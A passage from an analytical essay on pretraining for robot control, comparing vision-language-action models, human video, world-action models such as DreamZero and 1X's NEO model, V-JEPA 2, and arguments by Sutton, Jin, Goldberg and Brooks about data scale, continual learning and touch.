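On laundry folding, espresso making and box building, π0.7 performed about as well as separate models that the company had trained by reinforcement learning for each task. It needed no practice of its own to reach that level because those models had already practised, and it had learned partly from recordings of them. When Ai and colleagues left all recordings of earlier models out of the training data, performance fell on all of these tasks. Whether the result supports scaling pretraining alone therefore depends on whether recorded practice counts as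 pretraining, which is disputed.

In one test, π0.7 folded T-shirts on a large two-armed industrial robot for which the company had no laundry data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators steering the same robot through this task for the first time. π0.7 gripped the cloth from above, which suited the longer arms, instead of copying the tilted grip that people had used on the smaller robots.

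The training data included shirt folding on other robots and other tasks on this robot, so only the combination was new in this test. The model was adapting a skill it had already learned, like a cyclist riding a slightly different bicycle, rather than learning a new one.

New tasks raise the same difficulty. The robot could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones, although the company had collected no robot data for these tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single command, so a person had to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. The second model learned the order of the steps without any new recordings of movements.

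Ai and colleagues acknowledge that similar appliances appeared in human video and outside datasets, and that their data is so broad that they find it hard to tell how new an instruction is. When they tested the value of this breadth, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on unfamiliar short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This supports the idea that variety produces the new combinations, but it also means the abilities depend on what the data covers. Physical Intelligence ran all the tests itself.

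π0.7 is mixed evidence for Børnich's slogan. Broad robot training made fine-tuning on each task unnecessary, at least for the tasks the company tried. But like π0.6, the model received its robot data after web pretraining, so it doesn't test Sinha's order either.

### When human video helps a robot

Recording people is much cheaper than steering robots, so the case for physical pretraining is stronger if recordings of people can serve as training data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) found that whether they could depended on how much robot data the model had already been trained on.

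The study, from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, used 14 hours of human recordings. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software reconstructed their hand movements. Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 either on robot data alone or on an equal mix of robot and human data. They then tested the fine-tuned models on something that only the human recordings showed.

| Test | Robot data only | With human data |
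| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

These gains depended on pretraining. The human recordings didn't help when the researchers started from a plain vision-language model, or from one trained on a quarter of the variety in their robot data. Clear gains appeared when pretraining covered at least three-quarters of that variety, and adding data from other kinds of robot increased them further. The model's internal activations for human and robot recordings also became more alike as the variety of robot pretraining data grew.

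The amount of data may explain why GEN-1 could use the reverse order, starting with human recordings and adding robot data only at the end. Fourteen hours may be too little to teach a model what human and robot hands have in common, so the model must have learned this already. Half a million hours recorded with grippers could teach much of it directly. Neither company has tested the other's training order.

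Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, compared the two kinds of pretraining data more directly. They pretrained a video-based controller on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video or 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then fine-tuned both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. Software estimated the movements of people's hands from the video and converted them to the robot's format. The researchers measured the loss in predicting robot actions:

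| Pretraining data | Tasks used in fine-tuning | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Human video did slightly better on familiar tasks and about 20 per cent better on unfamiliar ones, where more robot data barely helped. Ma and colleagues attribute this to variety. Robots often work at fixed stations on scripted tasks, while people film themselves in kitchens, workshops and gardens. People also work faster, so a hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 action sequences, against 8,000 for the robots. Matching the datasets by hours therefore gave human video many more examples. Hours are still a reasonable measure for a company deciding what to collect, because it pays for people's time.

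The unfamiliar test tasks may not have been equally new to both models. Ma and colleagues kept these tasks out of the robot pretraining data but don't describe filtering them out of the human video, which might show people doing them.

The study's most impressive results come from a different comparison. On a real two-armed robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 90 per cent with new ones. The comparison model succeeded in 40 and 0 per cent, but it had no pretraining on physical interaction. The abstract presents these gains alongside the claim about robot data, so a reader could easily think that the comparison model was pretrained on robot data. The study supports its claim that human video beats robot recordings only with a lower prediction loss, not with real-world success rates.

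Ma and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, of a different form from Generalist's:

L = a − b ln(D)

Under this law, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same amount, which is about 0.0005 for unfamiliar tasks if calculated from only the 100-hour and 5,000-hour results. Halving the loss from 0.0204 would therefore take about 600,000 times as much video, more than anyone could collect. But a robot may not need the loss to fall that far. On unfamiliar tasks, pretraining on human video gave a loss only 24 per cent lower than no physical pretraining, yet on the real robot the model pretrained on video scored 90 per cent and the other scored zero.

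Other results make it hard to tell which is better. Kadam and Parsa report that LingBot-VLA, a model pretrained on robot recordings, kept improving as its developers increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The robot data in *HumanScale* may have been too uniform.

*AtomEgo* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of human video also depends on how developers combine it with robot data. The team added about 1,080 hours of human video to its robot data and tested the resulting models on seven real tasks. It compared mixing all the data together with training in stages, first on human video, then on a small set of matching human and robot demonstrations, and finally on robot data. Under normal conditions, training in stages raised a VLA's success rate from 43 to 64 per cent, while mixing raised it only to 46 per cent. Under changed conditions, the success rate rose from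 23 per cent to 41 or 43 per cent, depending on the method.

Adding human video lowered a video-based controller's overall success rate from 29 to 21 per cent. Ma and colleagues reported good results with this kind of model, although they trained on human video alone before introducing the robot. The models attempted each task only ten times under each condition, and often succeeded in all ten attempts or none. A single task going from complete failure to complete success would raise a condition's average by 14 points, so the decline could be chance.

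### Levine's objection to substitutes

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data limit what a model can learn. These substitutes include simulation, videos of people, and data from hand-held grippers like those Generalist uses. He compares them to a spork, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but isn't very good as either.

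Levine argues that a substitute for real robot data helps only with behaviour that meets three conditions. The robot must be able to do it, the substitute must be able to show it, and the model must not treat the substitute as a separate situation with its own rules. The third condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing a human hand from a robot's gripper. It can then learn how hands behave without applying this to grippers. Developers can hide the difference, for instance by masking the hands in the video, but this also removes information the model could have used. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to a large body of real robot data but objects to using them as a replacement.

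Levine has an interest in this conclusion, since his company has invested heavily in robot recordings. The evidence for his argument is also mixed. If better models separate human from robot data more sharply, human video should become less useful as pretraining improves. Kareer and colleagues, including Levine, found instead that the model's representations of human and robot data became more alike and that human video helped more. But this happened because the pretraining included varied data from real robots, which Levine says a model needs as its foundation.

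GEN-1 is a harder case for him, because it had no such foundation. An hour of robot data was enough to bring three tasks to 99 per cent success, so the difference between a person wearing grippers and a robot can't be a serious obstacle for every task. Wearable grippers may also produce better data than steering a robot remotely. Generalist points out that remote operators have no sense of touch and must cope with delays, so their movements are slower and clumsier than those of people working with their own hands.

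Generalist chose tasks that suit a pair of grippers and that a person can do in much the same way as the robot. Levine's limit would matter more where a robot has to use a strategy that no person would demonstrate, like the overhead grip that π0.7 used on shirts. It would also affect how much robot data each new task requires. On some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth as much task data. If the amount needed stops falling while Generalist keeps adding recordings of people, the company may have reached Levine's limit.

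## Robot policies built on video prediction models

Few companies could record half a million hours of people working with wearable grippers. Developers who need web data instead, but think image-and-text pretraining is the wrong starting point for robots, have turned to world-action models (WAMs), which are built on video-generation models. One example is 1X's January 2026 model for its NEO robot.

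### What video shows that captions leave out

Like 1X, NVIDIA argues in *Beyond VLAs* that a VLM learns to describe pictures but not to predict what happens to a mug when a gripper closes or how a towel folds. A video model has to predict these things because it must generate the towel's next position. Most video models also take written instructions, so they learn which visible changes go with a phrase like "fold the towel".

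*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between VLAs and video models with two commands. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned what she looks like from web data and how to move things from robot data. It can't untie a shoelace if that skill is missing from the robot data. A video model has probably been trained on footage of many people untying their shoes.

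Video doesn't specify how far a motor should turn, so a WAM divides the problem in two:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

- The first factor is the probability of a future scene, given what the robot has seen and what someone has asked it to do.
- The second is the probability of a set of motor commands, given the past and that future scene. A model that estimates this is called an inverse dynamics model.

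Web video can teach a model much of the first factor. For the second, a developer can use almost any recording of the robot, even one of random movements, because the model only has to learn which commands produce which visible motion, so expensive demonstrations of useful tasks matter less. The second factor leaves out the instruction, on the assumption that the predicted video already shows everything the commands depend on.

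Moritz Reuss, who wrote NVIDIA's overview of these models, calls such advantages hypotheses. He says simulations and a few early tests on real robots support them, but clean matched comparisons don't exist yet.

### One command through 1X's model

Suppose someone asks NEO to pull a tissue from a box:

1. NEO's camera takes a picture, and the video model receives it along with the written request.
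2. The video model starts from random noise and refines it into five seconds of video in which NEO reaches for the box and pulls out a tissue. This takes 11 seconds on several graphics processors.
3. The inverse dynamics model compares pairs of frames, eight frames apart. A network pretrained to judge depth processes both frames, and a flow-matching module works out the commands that would move NEO from the first to the second. The software averages many such estimates to smooth the motion, which takes another second.
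4. NEO carries out the commands.

NEO therefore needs 12 seconds of computing for 5 seconds of movement. If it waited for each new video before continuing, it would stand still about 70 per cent of the time. It also can't react if the box slides during those five seconds, because the whole plan comes from one picture. 1X lists replanning from new images as future work.

### 1X's own tests

1X ran each task 30 times. NEO had at least some success at steaming and ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish, although its robot training data was almost all picking things up and putting them down. It apparently never succeeded at drawing a smiley face or pouring cereal. 1X attributes NEO's success at unfamiliar tasks to web video and the 900 hours of egocentric video.

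The company also tested whether better videos lead to better actions. When a generated video was visibly wrong, such as one showing NEO picking up the whole tissue box, the robot almost never succeeded by following it. In the task of pulling out a tissue, generating eight videos and using the best one raised the success rate from 30 to 45 per cent.

That gain is much smaller than choosing among eight independent videos could give. If each video had an independent 30 per cent chance of leading to success, at least one of the eight would work 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^8). Either the choice between videos was poor, or all eight tended to share a fault that nobody could see. The difference could also be due to chance. 1X must have run a number of trials other than 30, because no whole number of successes in 30 gives 45 per cent. With 20 trials, the difference would be only nine successes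 against six.

Inaccurate depth is one fault that is hard to see in generated video. Most web video comes from a single camera, and 1X found that its robot NEO sometimes reached too far or not far enough even though the generated video showed it succeeding. Fine-tuning reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

To find out which data mattered, 1X asked people to accept or reject videos generated from three sets of 500 starting pictures and instructions. Training on more detailed captions, written by a VLM, improved the results on all three sets. Egocentric video helped with new tasks and unfamiliar objects but made no difference or slightly hurt results on tasks like those in the robot data. In trials on the robot, which weren't blind, all versions did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, the only familiar task. Only the version trained with both detailed captions and egocentric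 video ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish.

The ablations partly support Sinha, since human video from an earlier training stage improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, while performance on familiar ones depended on the robot data. But training still ended with NEO's own data, only five months before 1X declared that robotics was "not a fine-tuning problem".

In June, Børnich said in 1X's announcement that reaching full autonomy fastest meant controlling everything "down to pre-training your own video foundation models". The most charitable reading is that the company reached this conclusion because fine-tuning hadn't fixed a weakness from pretraining. Pretraining on web video had supplied most of the general ability, but it had also produced weak depth perception, which persisted after 70 hours of robot data. A company that runs its own pretraining can include stereo video and robot recordings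 from the start. 1X hasn't explained the change in these terms, and its new laboratory doesn't appear to have released a model that would test the idea.

### The same robot data after different pretraining

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA came closer to a controlled test. Their WAM, DreamZero, starts from Wan, an open video model with 14 billion parameters, and generates video and motor commands together in one network. They trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices, and avoided repeating tasks.

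The researchers trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings. One version of each started from a plain vision-language model, and the other had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data. A separate set of models used DROID, a public dataset recorded with a single Franka arm. The tests used new surroundings and new objects, and the scores give credit for partly finished tasks.

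| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs from a plain VLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% | Not reported |

The new tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned them some of their partial credit. On the Franka arm, DreamZero finished the task in 9 of 40 attempts, GR00T in 5 and π0.5 in 3.

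The last column is the most relevant to Børnich's slogan. Both kinds of model received identical robot data at the end of training, and only the kind pretrained on video learned much from it. This is good evidence that pretraining determines what a model can learn from robot data added late in training. The comparison doesn't test Sinha's preferred order, since DreamZero received no AgiBot data until Wan's own training was over.

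Ye and colleagues compared the models after the same number of training steps, with the same number of examples per step. But Reuss estimates that a WAM processes about ten times as many tokens per example, so DreamZero probably used far more computing power. Model size alone doesn't explain the result. After the same shortened training, a VLA with 14 billion parameters scored zero on easy pick-and-place tasks, while DreamZero scored 50 per cent. A 5-billion-parameter version of DreamZero scored 21 per cent.

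The choice of data also favoured the WAM. In another test, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a single task. The VLAs that had earlier robot training did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables, and worse only at packing fruit. Video pretraining seems most valuable where demonstrations are varied and few, so it may add little for a company that wants a robot to do one job and can spend a week recording demonstrations of it.

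DreamZero can also learn from video without any record of actions. Its score on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38 to 54 per cent after it trained on 12 minutes of video of people doing them, although the standard errors were 8 and 10 points, so the gain could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a developer could add a skill by filming it, and the model would infer the commands from what it had already learned about controlling the robot's body.

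DreamZero is much faster than 1X's model. The robot carries out one 1.6-second group of commands while the software prepares the next, and real camera images replace the predicted frames as they arrive, so errors in the video don't build up. Engineering improvements cut the computing time per group from 5.7 seconds to 0.15, on two of NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips. The last part of that speed-up lowered the table-clearing score from 83 to 74 per cent. Ye and colleagues also expect DreamZero to struggle with jobs that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

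### Tests by outsiders

NVIDIA measured all of those results itself. *RoboArena* describes a more independent test. Evaluators at seven academic institutions each choose their own tasks and compare two policies on a real Franka arm without knowing which is which. Their preferences produce a ranking similar to Elo ratings in chess. In one 2026 version of the ranking, DreamZero had 1,750 points, π0.5 had 1,622 and π0 had 1,475.

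On the usual Elo scale, a policy with a lead of Δ points should win a comparison with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

DreamZero's 128-point lead over π0.5 gives it about a 68 per cent chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. The advantage is clear but smaller than in NVIDIA's own tests on the AgiBot, where DreamZero led by more than a factor of two.

By June, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a newer NVIDIA WAM, had reached 1,881. Two days later, a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI overtook it with 1,924, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. NVIDIA co-developed the benchmark, though outside evaluators do the scoring. NVIDIA says it trained the base model behind its Cosmos policies on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. That is closer to Sinha's recipe than DreamZero is, but the two models differ in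 too many other ways to attribute the improvement to the action data.

WAMs have also done well on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA staff. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that Cosmos3-Nano-Policy moved ahead of π0.5 and DreamZero there too. In September 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* claimed that its 7-billion-parameter WAM had the highest success rate so far, with less than half as many parameters as the previous best open model. These leaderboards rank finished systems with different data, sizes and budgets, so they can't show how much of a model's success comes from video.

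*OpenWAM* (2026) removed one of those differences by comparing a WAM and a VLA, neither of which had robot pretraining. In simulation, the WAM did better under conditions like those in the training data, but the VLA generalised better to altered ones. This is nearly the opposite of NVIDIA's claim. The two studies may have measured different abilities, because many of the simulated alterations change how a scene looks, while DreamZero's hardest tests required new movements. VLM pretraining covers objects in a wide range of lighting, whereas video pretraining includes more ways of moving them. *OpenWAM* also found that large and varied pretraining data could make up for either weakness.

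Some developers already combine the two approaches. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a VLA, but a separate world model can give it a picture of how the scene should look after the next step. According to NVIDIA's overview, versions without these pictures failed on some tasks that went against habits in the training data.

### Predicting without pixels

A model that generates video must predict every pixel, including details that don't matter to the robot, such as the pattern on a tablecloth. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) instead uses an approach that LeCun has long favoured. During pretraining, the model sees a video with parts hidden and predicts its own encoder's abstract numerical representation of those parts. It can therefore ignore details that are impossible to predict.

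V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained a second version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, so that it could predict how the robot's actions change the scene. To control a robot, the software searches for the actions a that minimise

distance(P(s, a), g).

- s is the description of the current camera image.
- P(s, a) is the predicted description after the robot takes those actions.
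- g is the description of an image showing the goal.

With this method, the robot chooses actions by their predicted results instead of copying a demonstrator, as it would in behaviour cloning. V-JEPA 2 could grasp and move objects with Franka arms in new surroundings, without training on the particular tasks or receiving rewards. However, someone had to supply the intermediate goals for these tasks, so the robot didn't have to work out what to do first. V-JEPA 2 is also limited in how well it can predict people's next actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it scored 39.7 per cent for including the next action among five guesses in a test on kitchen videos.

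Abstract prediction can help VLAs as well. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) gave VLAs the extra task of predicting future scenes. The VLAs did best under unfamiliar conditions when they predicted abstract features that capture what objects are. Predicting features designed to reconstruct the image was still better than learning actions alone.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) measured how much this kind of foresight can add to an existing policy. A VLA proposed eight actions, and a world model predicted their results and chose the action whose result was closest to the next goal. Success on 16 simulated tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent, and on new variants of familiar objects from 25 to 49 per cent. With new objects or movements, success stayed near zero. Where the researchers could check, the world model captured 82 per cent of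 the gain from a perfect simulator, so the main obstacle was that the VLA had not proposed a good action. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when every attempt fails.

### From 50,000 to 200,000 hours

If WAMs get their general ability from video pretraining, more video should help. The largest test so far used Kairos 3.2, a WAM pretrained on egocentric video. When its developers increased the video from 50,000 to 200,000 hours, success on a real robot after a few demonstrations rose from 46.4 to 75.0 per cent, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026). This is better evidence than Ma and colleagues had, since they measured mainly prediction loss and used at most 5,000 hours of video.

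The failure rate fell from 53.6 to 25.0 per cent with four times as much video. If failures follow a power law, as prediction errors often do, the exponent is

α = ln(53.6 / 25.0) / ln 4 ≈ 0.55.

Another fourfold increase, to 800,000 hours, would then give about 88 per cent success, and 3.2 million hours would give about 95 per cent. But two results aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Success can't keep rising by 28.6 points with every fourfold increase, because the next increase would take it past 100 per cent.

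The result also needs confirmation. Le Fil Robotique publishes AI-written summaries without a human reading them first, and this one doesn't give the number of trials or tasks. The percentages could reflect 13 and 21 successes out of 28, or a larger test. The figures come from the model's developers. Kairos 3.2 also reportedly scored 96.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 87.8 per cent for ΔWAM. Letting its world model choose between actions added only 0.7 points on another simulated benchmark, where it already succeeded nine times out of ten.

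Video pretraining has plenty of room to scale further, since roboticists have yet to test it on anything like the scale of today's language models. Reuss estimates that pretraining a video model of Wan's size and adapting it for a robot takes about 5 × 10^22 operations. That is 7.4 times as many as for one small VLA trained from scratch, but less than a tenth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Wan's developers haven't published a figure, so the estimate uses the amount of data from another video model.

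### Plausible video and correct physics

A video model learns to produce clips that resemble its training data, and a clip can look right without being physically possible. Reuss gave Google's Veo 3.1 a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of it pressing the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the steps came in the right order, but the lever never went fully down, and at times the arm seemed to pull it up. The two-fingered gripper also turned into a four-fingered hand. He made only one attempt, with no training on robots, so the test shows only how such models perform before that training.

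Video models still make mistakes after training on robot data. Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to errors in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out. They find this encouraging because a better video model should produce a better robot, but that holds only if the model becomes more accurate about contact and distance. Improving its lighting and textures can please human viewers without helping a robot. 1X tries to avoid this by choosing between versions of its model partly by whether the generated video yields the same commands that the real robot used.

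Video also carries no direct record of force or touch. A jar with a stuck lid may look exactly like one that opens easily, so the right commands can depend on something the predicted frames don't show. This breaks the assumption behind the division into video and actions. 1X addresses this partly through mechanical design. It built NEO to give way on contact much as a person does, so that a movement copied from human video often produces roughly the right force. Another approach is to add other kinds of data. ACE ROBOTICS (2026), the Chinese company that makes Kairos, says that version 3.1 takes in force and touch signals as well as images. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world-action model" over "video-action model" partly because future versions might predict touch too. But someone would have to collect this data with sensors, since web video doesn't contain it.

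## Whether any fixed dataset can cover the physical world

Better sensors could record the force and touch that web video leaves out, but some researchers think no set of recordings can prepare a robot for everything it will meet. In their view, it must keep learning after deployment. Learning this way without losing earlier knowledge is called continual learning. Its best-known advocate is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning.

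### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed published the argument in 2024 as *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. Javed had presented an earlier version in March 2023, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises. The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system that acts and learns. The agent can't observe everything that matters or store the best action for every situation, so it has to approximate. An approximation tuned to the part of the world the agent is in now can work better than one meant to fit everywhere, but the agent has to keep revising it.

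Suppose a robot can remember only one number, the force it takes to open a cupboard door. Doors take 10 newtons in one house and 30 in the next. A robot that always uses 20, as a compromise, is wrong by 10 newtons at every door. A second robot has learned the value 10 in the first house and, after each door, corrects its number by half the error. In the new house, its errors are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 newtons. Its total error is larger than the fixed robot's after three doors (35 newtons against 30) but smaller after four (37.5 against 40), and the difference grows with each door after that.

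So learning helps if the robot stays in a house long enough, but only because its memory is so small. A robot with room for both numbers could open one door, notice which kind of house it was in, and get every later door right without learning anything new. Javed and Sutton expect the real world to have far too many kinds of house for a robot to store a number for each. More data wouldn't remove this limit, because a model still has to fit the data into a limited number of weights. The world is bigger than any model, but it's still unclear how much of it a robot needs to capture to do useful work.

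The two men have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with an investment firm, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because a program that generates a world generates a very small one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Somebody would have to know which echoes to simulate, and that takes an expert who has already understood the problem. (Sutton mentions that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day.)

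### Sutton's objections to language models

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton make a broader case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that because imitation has a ceiling, agents will have to generate their own data by acting. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

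"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that an agent should have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations, so that it can pursue goals that take months, and that its rewards should come from measurable consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. Experts who judge an answer before anyone has tried it can reward only ideas that already look good to them. A system trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and more imitation of the same people wouldn't have corrected it.

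Silver and Sutton concede that reinforcement learning programs such as AlphaZero, which learned in simulators with clear rewards, did not extend to open-ended problems, while human data gave language models their breadth. AlphaProof also learns in a closed setting, where a proof checker can verify each proof with certainty. Its results show that experience can take a system well beyond its examples, but not that this works in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

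In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said more bluntly that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He added that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another. Patel replied that pretraining gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience, citing models' gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He agreed that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge, but said that in practice they get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better.

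Sutton's complaint about goals fits a base model better than one that developers have trained on checkable answers, because that training defines a right answer. His complaint that a model doesn't change when something surprises it applies to both kinds once they're released. Robotics hasn't so far supported his argument about getting locked in, since the broadly capable robot models all started from text, video or recordings that people made.

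### Jin's proposed test

Jun Jin, a roboticist at the same university, applied the big world hypothesis to robots in a talk in Edmonton on 21 May 2026. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jin accepts that pretraining gives a robot a strong start. But a different drawer handle, a worn tool or a new user can make a familiar task unfamiliar, and such changes never stop. He therefore thinks a robot's ability has to keep growing through its own contact with the world.

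Jin offers two small studies of his own as evidence. In one, a pretrained grasping policy had to avoid obstacles it had never seen. Extra guidance during the movement could change its path but couldn't produce kinds of movement the policy had never learned. In the other, recordings of everyday human activities helped a surgical robot only where the everyday and surgical tasks involved similar motions. As Jin says, these were small models, so we can't infer from them what happens after half a million hours of training.

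If experience is what has to scale, someone needs to measure it. Jin proposes counting "effective experience":

N_eff = w(e₁) + w(e₂) + … + w(e_T)

Each e is one interaction: what the robot saw, what it did, what happened next, any reward or correction, and what resources it used. The weight w is how much that interaction adds to skills the robot can reuse. One failure that a person corrects may add much more than ten thousand easy successes.

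I think the weight w is the weak point, because Jin defines it by the future ability an interaction produces and doesn't say how to measure it beforehand. If researchers calculated w from later performance, performance would rise with effective experience by definition. They would have to set the weights before measuring performance, for instance by how far the outcome differed from the robot's prediction.

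His held-out test is more promising. An evaluator runs one long stream of activity and secretly changes the objects, the layout, the friction, the robot's body or what the user wants. The robot isn't told when anything has changed or which task it is doing. The evaluator then compares the robot with the best alternative available at each moment, such as a VLA specialised for that situation, a recovery routine or a human correction:

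regret rate = average of (return of the best alternative − return of the robot)

The return is the reward earned over the next few steps. If the best alternative would earn 8 points and the robot earns 6, the regret is 2. For a robot that keeps learning, Jin expects regret to jump after each change, with the jumps getting smaller and shorter over time. For a robot with fixed weights, the size of a jump should depend only on how unfamiliar the change is.

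The test would count against Jin if a broadly pretrained robot with fixed weights kept its regret as low as a learning robot's, because pretraining would then have been enough for those changes. But nobody has run the test. Jin labels the curves in his slides "Conceptual illustration only", and he says no current benchmark is suitable. LIBERO is divided into separate tasks, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 are bounded and not physical. So the talk contains an argument and a proposed experiment, but no result that would justify the "cannot" in its title.

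### The 100,000-year data gap

Even without Jin's test, we can ask how today's robot data compares with the text behind language models. In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in the journal *Science Robotics* that robots were 100,000 years of data behind. His figure is roughly the time one person would need to read a large language model's training text. Shafiullah, in *General robot behavior from an interpolation perspective*, gives hours for Llama 3 that come from the same kind of calculation, at 1.33 tokens per word and 238 words per minute:

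15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.33 ≈ 11.3 trillion words

11.3 trillion words ÷ 238 per minute ≈ 790 million hours ≈ 90,000 years

The gap depends a great deal on which robot dataset goes on the other side. The last column divides 790 million hours by each dataset:

| Dataset | Hours | Llama 3's text is larger by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open X-Embodiment (public robot data) | 4,000 | about 200,000 times |
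| π0's private robot data | 10,000 | 79,000 times |
| GPT-2's text | 475,000 | about 1,700 times |
| GEN-1's recordings of people | 500,000 | about 1,600 times |

By this measure, physical pretraining has reached the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was collecting in late 2025, matching Llama 3 would take about 1,500 years. The company's dataset nearly doubled in the five months before GEN-1, but steady collection at that weekly rate accounts for almost all of the increase.

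Robots at work could collect data much faster. If 100,000 of them recorded ten hours a day, they would need a little over two years. Goldberg proposes a similar solution, in which engineers use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, and the robots gather data on the job. He has a stake in the idea because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots on this model.

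An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling things, though. In an hour, a reader gets through about 19,000 tokens, while a two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second gets 2.5 million numbers, most nearly identical to the ones before. Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, and children are a counterexample. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that a seven-year-old who opens an unfamiliar drawer has had at most seven years of data. That is about 61,000 hours including sleep, or an eighth of GEN-1's dataset.

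Zhang and Deng conclude that scale alone can't explain the difference, and they look for an explanation in the design of the nervous system. A believer in pretraining can reply that evolution served as the child's pretraining, and even Sutskever accepts this for movement. The child also chose its own actions and felt the results, so it may have learned more from each hour.

Full coverage may be unnecessary for a narrow job. Shafiullah, who works at Meta and Berkeley, thinks today's robots mostly interpolate between examples, and that this is fine if the examples are good and varied enough. He describes small policies that each do one task, such as opening doors, and work in new places without fine-tuning. But he has to make a separate policy for each task, which is still far from a general robot.

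### Touch that nobody records

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, objects to the kind of data more than to the amount. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that robots can't learn dexterity from video of people, because people's hands rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment in which a woman picked up and lit a match, then tried again with numbed fingertips. She could still see just as well, but she fumbled and took several times as long.

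Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and encode sound and light. Nobody has done this for touch. In partial support, Zhang and Deng report that no family of sensors matches human skin in resolution, speed and force at once. They also report that people tighten a slipping grip by reflex within a tenth of a second, before they could see the slip.

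However, robots already do some delicate jobs without touch. π0 has no touch input, and a later model in its family did the key and greasy-pan tasks in the robot olympics. Surgeons used da Vinci operating robots for two decades with almost no sense of touch, judging force by how the tissue moved. The person with numb fingertips also eventually lit the match. This suggests that vision can often replace touch, though the work is slower and less reliable. It can't replace touch when a hand is searching inside a bag, and the surgeons could draw on a lifetime of touching things.

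Brooks's argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on web video but a weaker one to pretraining itself, since developers could also pretrain on touch recordings. But they would have to build that dataset almost from scratch.

### Half a million hours of driving

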